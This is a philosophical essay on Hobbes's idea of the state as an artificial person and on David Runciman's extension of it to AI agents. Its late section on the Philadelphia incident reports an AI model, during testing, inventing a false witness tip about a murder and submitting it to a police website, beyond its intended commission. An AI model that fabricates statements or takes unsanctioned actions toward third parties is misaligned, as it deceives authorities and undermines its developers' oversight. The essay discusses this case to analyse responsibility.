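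Johan Olsthoorn is usually counted with Vinx among the critics, though he rejects less of the fiction view than Vinx does. In *Leviathan Inc.* (2020), he accepts that the sovereign represents the finished commonwealth by fiction, but denies that this fiction creates it. He argues that the sovereign first represents each citizen individually, with that citizen's authority, and that this turns the multitude into one body. The sovereign can bear the person of the commonwealth only once that body exists. Hobbes obscured the point by writing in the English *Leviathan* that the sovereign bears only one person. Olsthoorn calls this a glitch that the Latin edition corrected.

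Olsthoorn supports this with a history of Hobbes's vocabulary. In the works of 1640 and 1642, a person was anything to which the law could ascribe words and actions, and a "civil person" was a group of people joined by covenants. Hobbes changed the meaning of "person" in *Leviathan*, but Olsthoorn argues that he kept his old idea of the state as an incorporation of individuals, except that a multitude now became one by authorising a representative instead of by promising obedience. Simendić (2018), in *Persona Civitatis and Thomas Hobbes's Definition of a Commonwealth*, similarly argues against both Skinner and Runciman that Hobbes's commonwealth includes flesh-and-blood people as well as the person that the sovereign bears.

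Brito Vieira can agree with much of this. She also thinks that the sovereign represents each subject truly and all of them as one by fiction, and she sees no conflict between the two, because he represents each subject in what they all share, the desire for peace. She disagrees with Olsthoorn about whether the separate authorisations are enough. Hobbes says that investors in a joint-stock company seek their own gain, not the common benefit of the body, and Brito Vieira doubts that a state like this would last. She thinks its subjects must also come to see themselves as a people. Her account of how states survive is plausible, but Olsthoorn's account of how Hobbes's state begins is simpler and requires only the covenant.

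In his 2009 essay on Hobbes's theory of representation, Runciman takes the opposite view. He separates authorisation from representation, arguing that the subjects authorise the sovereign but the sovereign represents the state. Brito Vieira objects that Hobbes also describes the sovereign as representing the subjects. She is right about the wording, since Hobbes calls the sovereign the representative "of all and every one of the multitude" and elsewhere "the absolute representative of all the subjects".

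The separation is still useful to people who don't want Hobbes's politics. The essay's title is a question about whether his theory was anti-democratic or proto-democratic. His terms of authorisation were not democratic, since subjects give it without limit and cannot take it back. Fleming keeps the triangle but argues that authorisation need not be unanimous, unlimited or irrevocable. On his version, voters can dismiss a government and the treaties it made still bind the state.

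### Can something without a will act?

Runciman gave his own view of the modern state in the 2003 chapter subtitled "the sovereignty of a fiction", where he argued that the state acts, with real effects, yet is no one in particular. He compared it with money. People once routinely asked what money and the state are, but hardly anyone does now.

Lever grants that these questions are hard. But she objects that Runciman set aside particular people and associations at the outset, when she thinks they offered the most promising way of understanding the state as something people live with and not just a legal fiction. She also criticises the volume's editors for leaving out the groups between citizen and state, which made the state seem "desperately abstract". The omission is odd because the book includes a chapter by a historian of pluralism.

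The fiction reading is partly compatible with her view. Runciman can accept that a tax demand comes from a named official in a particular office. On Brito Vieira's version, the state depends on such people, because the fiction lasts only while officials and citizens keep up the practices that go with it. This explains what keeps the state going, but not whether the state itself does anything when the official sends the demand.

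The central question in the dispute is whether something with no will of its own can be said to act. Fleming thinks it is enough that we attribute the sovereign's acts to the state. Rilla thinks more is needed, and his best example is Argentina. After the military regime of 1976 to 1983, the democratic government could have disowned the regime's crimes as the work of usurpers. Instead it acknowledged them as "state terrorism" and paid reparations. To Rilla this looks like a state admitting blame, which would be strange if the state were only a character controlled by someone else.

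Fleming replies that the crimes were Argentina's on his theory too, because enough Argentines probably accepted the regime as legitimate for it to count as authorised. He adds that if only decent governments could act for a state, no state would be responsible for what a tyranny did. His reply explains why Argentina should pay, but Rilla also asked about guilt.

In *The Elements of Law*, his first political work, Hobbes wrote that a body politic is a fictitious body with a fictitious will, so it cannot be unjust, because injustice requires "a natural and very will". Brito Vieira compares this argument with that of Innocent IV, who protected corporations from excommunication by treating them as fictions. By that reasoning, Argentina can owe its victims money, but the guilt belongs to the men who gave the orders and carried them out.

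## From artificial person to artificial agent: the argument about AI in The Handover

A state can borrow money and go to war even though it has no will of its own. In *The Handover* (2023), Runciman uses this fact to think about AI. He argues that people have been building "artificial versions of ourselves" for hundreds of years, in the form of states such as the UK and corporations such as BP. He thinks states, corporations and AI are all far more powerful than any of us, were made for our own safety and convenience, and have no conscience.

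Runciman opens his first chapter with a management-training exercise. A team has to cross a carpet that stands for a shark-infested river, using pieces of paper as islands, and nobody can get across alone. The team must combine its strength and also decide how to cross. Runciman argues that a group can do one without the other. The migrant labourers who built Qatar's stadiums for the 2022 World Cup supplied collective strength but had almost no say, while a team of architects can decide things together and leave the dangerous work to others. AI can also have one ability without the other, since an algorithm solves problems without having a body. So when he turns to the state, he asks separately whether it can think and whether it can act.

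### Robot, algorithm or mind?

Hobbes begins *Leviathan* by saying that people imitate nature, which is God's art, when they make machines. If life is only a motion of limbs, he asks, why not say that a watch has "an artificiall life"? He describes the heart as a spring, the nerves as strings and the joints as wheels. People can even imitate man, by making the commonwealth or state, which is "but an Artificiall Man", bigger and stronger than natural man and meant to protect him. Runciman notices that Hobbes also makes the reverse comparison, because he thinks that people move like machines.

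Hobbes calls such machines "automata", and Runciman first tries the modern equivalent, a robot. The state would be a robot built from living people who join willingly. It would have a mechanism that makes it reliable, and it wouldn't age as people do. But we can touch a robot, as we can a watch, and nobody has ever touched the Leviathan, since the giant made of little people on the book's frontispiece is only a picture.

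Runciman suggests that the state may be an algorithm, like a recipe. We can't eat a recipe, but we can eat what it produces, and the state likewise produces safer and healthier people. He moves on without saying what is wrong with this suggestion. One difficulty is that a recipe does nothing unless somebody follows it, and Hobbes wanted a state that would act.

In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), the historian of science George Dyson read the Leviathan as a "diffuse, distributed, artificial organism", closer to the networked computing of the twenty-first century than to the separate machines of the twentieth. Runciman takes this to mean that the state is an artificial neural network, which combines our thoughts into something greater than their sum. He calls it a nice idea that doesn't fit. Hobbes never described the state as a thinking machine, any more than he believed that a watch thinks.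 He thought groups were usually stupider than their members. He preferred monarchy and accepted that a monarch might be an idiot, because the state was supposed to work whoever was in charge.

Dyson has a little more support in Hobbes than Runciman allows. Later in the same introduction, Hobbes calls the state's counsellors its memory, and equity and laws "an artificiall Reason and Will". But the counsellors are human beings and the sovereign makes the laws, so Runciman seems right that the state has no intelligence apart from theirs.

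Runciman rejects the reading of Hobbes's state as a vast non-human intelligence, but some readers missed this. Blake Smith's *Cyborgs Old & New* praises him for reminding us that Hobbes explicitly conceived of the state that way. The book does discuss collective intelligence, but through the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet. Bryan Appleyard's review *Leviathan 2.0* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2023) quotes a line from the book about how a well-run democracy might achieve "genuine collective artificial intelligence", which the Leviathan never can.

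Runciman himself calls the state an artificial agent, which "exists to act in the world". Its decisions are as good or bad as human decisions usually are, but they have consequences on a scale no individual could manage. He explains this idea with the old meaning of *persona*, a mask. The wearer speaks but wants the audience to believe that the mask is speaking, so that whatever it represents has a real presence in the world. Together, the mask and its wearer make "a powerful artificial creature" that is more than either.

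Runciman was less careful in conversation. In November 2023 he told the journalist Helen Lewis that *Leviathan* starts by saying "the state is a robot", and that a state has no beliefs because "it's just a bloody robot". He had written about the mask since the 1990s, but he came to the automaton late. In the *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (2023), he says he had read the book at various times before the automaton struck him as something "I'd never really focused on before".

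### What the agent explains about AI

Runciman first concludes from this that acting does not require thinking. His simplest example is a thermostat, which turns on the heating without knowing what it is doing or why. If he is right, we can ask what an AI system does, and who should answer for it, without first settling whether it understands anything. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) takes a similar approach to language models, calling them "a new kind of social actor" because their outputs influence how people behave. It adds that this implies neither consciousness nor moral agency.

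The thermostat also shows how broad the word "agent" is. If a thermostat counts as an agent, calling states and AI agents doesn't explain what is special about them, so Runciman also has to point to their scale and their part in making decisions.

His second, historical claim is that modern states and corporations are the forerunners of AI, and also its "begetters", since their money and power made it possible. Ancient Rome was not a robot, he argues, because nobody could copy it elsewhere, whereas Denmark and South Korea, which have little else in common, have both prospered on something like the same blueprint. He calls the resulting surge in wealth and life expectancy the First Singularity, after the futurists' name for the transformation they expect from AI. This part of the argument owes little to Hobbes and does not depend on the watch analogy in *Leviathan*.

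Runciman thinks the pressing question is how AI will deal with the artificial agents that already exist. States and corporations may fight over who controls it, or all three may cooperate and leave human beings out, since they may have more in common with one another than with us. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to see the future as a contest between humans and machines, and argues that we will have to decide "what kind of artificiality we can live with".

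While promoting the book, Runciman used OpenAI as an example. Its board had just dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Runciman told Lewis that it was "a bit like him being fired by Chat GPT". Altman's talent did not help him, because the board of six had the votes. Runciman concluded that an organisation's internal structure matters as much as the algorithm it builds. Altman's return within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, complicates that conclusion. The board had the formal power to dismiss him but could not make the dismissal last against the staff it depended on.

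### What he kept and what he left behind

Runciman himself connects Hobbes with AI. The connection between *The Handover* (2023) and his earlier scholarship is more a matter of inference, though some of it is clear. Two chapters of his 1997 book have "mask" in their titles, and in both books the mask lets us attribute words and actions to something that could not have produced them alone. He also still thinks, as he argued in 2003, that the state's actions have real effects even though the state is no one in particular.

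Runciman probably also inherited his suspicion of group minds from Hobbes. In *The Handover* he warns that people who want to silence an individual have often appealed to what the group thinks, and he expects "the computer says no" to be used in the same way. But he also doesn't want to reduce states and corporations to their members. Hobbes offered a way between these positions with his theory that a group needs a common representative but not a common mind.

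The biggest change is in what Runciman wants the theory to explain. In his early work he asked whose act it is when a government borrows or punishes, and so who has to answer for it. In *The Handover* he asks how human beings made something so much more powerful than themselves. That helps to explain why he now begins with Hobbes's automaton instead of the chapter on persons and authors, which has a lot about ownership and hardly anything about power.

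Runciman's move from artificial person to artificial agent weakens the idea of authorisation most. When he introduces the artificial agent, he explains why someone might wear a mask but not who gave them permission. For Hobbes, that permission distinguished an attorney from an impostor. The agent also replaces the "person by fiction", Runciman's old name for Hobbes's state, although a kind of fiction survives in the book. Appleyard quotes him describing the state as "something in which we believe" because it is organised to work like a machine. By contrast, the fiction in Runciman's reply to Skinner did not depend on anyone believing in it.

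### Can the state act in its own right?

In *The Handover*, Runciman writes that Hobbes called the state an "artificial person" because of its ability "to act in its own right". Runciman had earlier read Hobbes as saying that the state could act only through a representative. It is unclear whether he can hold both views.

Runciman can say that the state acts "in its own right" even though people act for it, if the phrase is about whose act it is. When a finance minister signs for a loan, the state owes the money. The passage about the mask supports this interpretation, since Runciman says there that the human being does the speaking. He had also never thought that needing a representative made the state's actions unreal.

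But the phrase suggests something stronger, that the state can act without anyone acting for it. On that reading, it conflicts with Runciman's earlier view, which classed the state with Hobbes's bridge, because a bridge cannot act unless someone acts for it. He also changes what he counts as the person. Previously it was the state, as distinct from the sovereign who spoke for it. Now the mask and its wearer together make up the creature, so the person includes the sovereign. This is awkward because Runciman had criticised the pluralists for failing to see that Hobbes kept the state and the sovereign apart.

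Simendić gives another reason for doubt. He says that in *Leviathan* Hobbes compares the commonwealth to an artificial man, and even to an artificial God, but never to an artificial or fictitious person. If he is right, Runciman's sentence attributes to Hobbes a phrase that Hobbes did not use of the state. The difference matters because the two expressions belong to different parts of the theory. The artificial man has a body made of people and moves, whereas the person has words and actions only because we attribute them to it. Runciman takes the power to act from the artificial man and the name "person" from the theory of persons.

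Simendić's point has limits. Hobbes does call the commonwealth "one person", so only the adjective is missing. And Simendić's view that the state includes flesh-and-blood people in one way fits *The Handover* better than Runciman's early work, because a state that contains soldiers and tax collectors can certainly do things. But Hobbes attributes the state's motion to sovereignty, an "Artificiall Soul" that gives "life and motion to the whole body", in a line that Australian Book Review quotes. Whether we call the state a man or a person, it moves because someone holds the sovereign power. Hobbes can therefore support only the modest interpretation of "in its own right".

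Paschal Donohoe, then an Irish government minister, objects in *Paschal Donohoe reviews David Runciman's The Handover* that states and corporations "do not have a life of their own", because they cannot exist independently of voters or shareholders. That dependence is real, but a state can need voters without needing any particular ones. Donohoe himself describes how a government that sets up social insurance can affect people's health for a century.

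In *David Runciman's armchair politics*, Eagleton (2023) makes the more serious complaint that Runciman never properly defines "artificial" and seems to use it to mean "collective". The second point is unfair, since Eagleton himself quotes Runciman describing crowds, which are collective, as things that "form and disperse naturally". But Eagleton also argues that the Leviathan was never as independent as Runciman makes out, because it served a particular class, opening markets and securing cheap labour by force. If he is right, calling the state an agent may hide the people who used it. The early theory handles this better than the later one, because it distinguishes the state from those who authorise it and those who speak for it, which at least gives us a reason to look for the people using it.

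### Is AI the reverse case?

The state has no voice, so a human being has to speak for it. A language model seems to be the opposite, since it produces sentences that no human wrote and, with access to the web, can fill in a form and send it. It can also wear masks, as Finn (2026) notes in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, where AI tools drop into "different performances of their own identities" when users instruct them to. Fleming took Hobbes's state to be a character rather than an actor, whereas the model looks more like an actor, though the performer is a program where Hobbes would have expected a man.

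The reversal is incomplete, because people train the model, give it instructions and decide what it can access. They are behind the mask in a sense, although they have usually finished their part before it produces any output. An AI agent that books a flight for its user arguably fits Hobbes's definition of an artificial person better than the state does, because it acts for someone else. But Hobbes assumed that the representative would be a human being, who could make a covenant and suffer for breaking it.

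A recent incident is a useful test of Runciman's argument, although he does not apply it to this case himself. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) prints the message, which began "I may have information regarding this case" and described remembering someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. None of it was true. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". The police say the tip went to spam and never reached a detective.

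Hobbes would have asked first who the author was. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, because it gave the commission and sending a form was arguably within it. On that view Anthropic owns the tip, as the merchant owned any purchase within his limit. Anthropic could answer that permission to use webpages is not permission to lie to the police. Its own report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), includes a category for a model submitting a sensitive form "when it should not have". But if the model exceeded its commission, Hobbes's rule makes the act the agent's alone, and this agent has no money and cannot be summoned by a court. Hobbes would also say that the police should have checked the agent's authority, but they could not have, because nothing in the message showed that an agent was involved.

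The model was the actor in the everyday sense, since it composed and sent the message. It is harder to say whom it represented, because it spoke as a witness who did not exist. The nearest thing in Hobbes is an actor on the stage, though this audience didn't know the character was invented.

In practice nobody needed to resolve any of this to decide who should answer for the tip. The police addressed the company, which they said "must strengthen its safeguards". Anthropic had found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, and they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The company briefed the White House about the cases involving government agencies, and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that it was modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely. This arrangement, in which the company takes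 the criticism and corrects the model, is close to the Roman law on shop owners and their managers that Skinner saw as Hobbes's likely model.

The case partly supports Runciman's argument. The model did something in the world, and it made no difference to the police whether the model understood what a murder is. A corporation and a city, both artificial agents by his definition, then had to deal with each other. But the term "agent" did not help establish who was responsible. For that, people relied on an older idea, found in Hobbes, that whoever sends a representative into the world must answer for it. *The Handover* passes over this idea when it introduces the term.

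### Two other accounts of the artificial

The historian Jill Lepore uses nearly the same vocabulary to describe something else. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026), according to the definition Finn quotes, the artificial state is the "digital communication infrastructure" through which governments and companies automate and ultimately control public discourse. Like Runciman, she goes back a long way, and the Kirkus review (2026) describes the book as a history of the machine age that begins in the seventeenth century and leads to "automatocracy", or rule by automation.

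For Runciman every modern state is artificial, and this is largely what makes it safe, because it keeps working under a bad ruler. Lepore's artificial state is a threat to constitutional democracy. Porchlight Books' *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026) quotes her calling it "government without consent, even government without humans". Hobbes's artificial man needs both consent and humans, since it is made of people who have each agreed to it. Lepore also thinks we can dismantle her artificial state, as earlier generations dismantled feudalism and slavery. Runciman, quoted by Eagleton, writes that the alternative to an imperfect state is "no state at all". They can both be right, because a country could remove the automated persuasion that worries Lepore and keep its treasury and army.

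Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi challenge the idea of an artificial agent more directly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they argue that regarding large models as "self-motivated agents in the making" is a category error. They prefer to compare the models with markets and bureaucracies, which systematically arrange relations among people. On their account, someone using a language model is in contact with the many people who wrote its training text, though it feels like dealing only with a machine.

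Like Runciman, Farrell and Shalizi compare AI with bureaucracy and say that the Singularity has already happened, dating it to the Industrial Revolution. But Runciman infers that bureaucracies are agents and so AI can be one, while Farrell and Shalizi infer that AI is no more an agent than a market is. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Runciman's agents don't need motives of their own, so a language model without motives can be an agent if a thermostat can.

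Their account puts many people back behind the mask. Those people are not authors in Hobbes's sense, however, because writing something that ends up in a training set does not authorise anyone to speak in your name. The account also explains the wording of the Philadelphia tip better than it explains why the tip was sent. The model could write like a witness because people have written that way, but none of those people sent a form to the police that night, and nobody at Anthropic had meant to send one.
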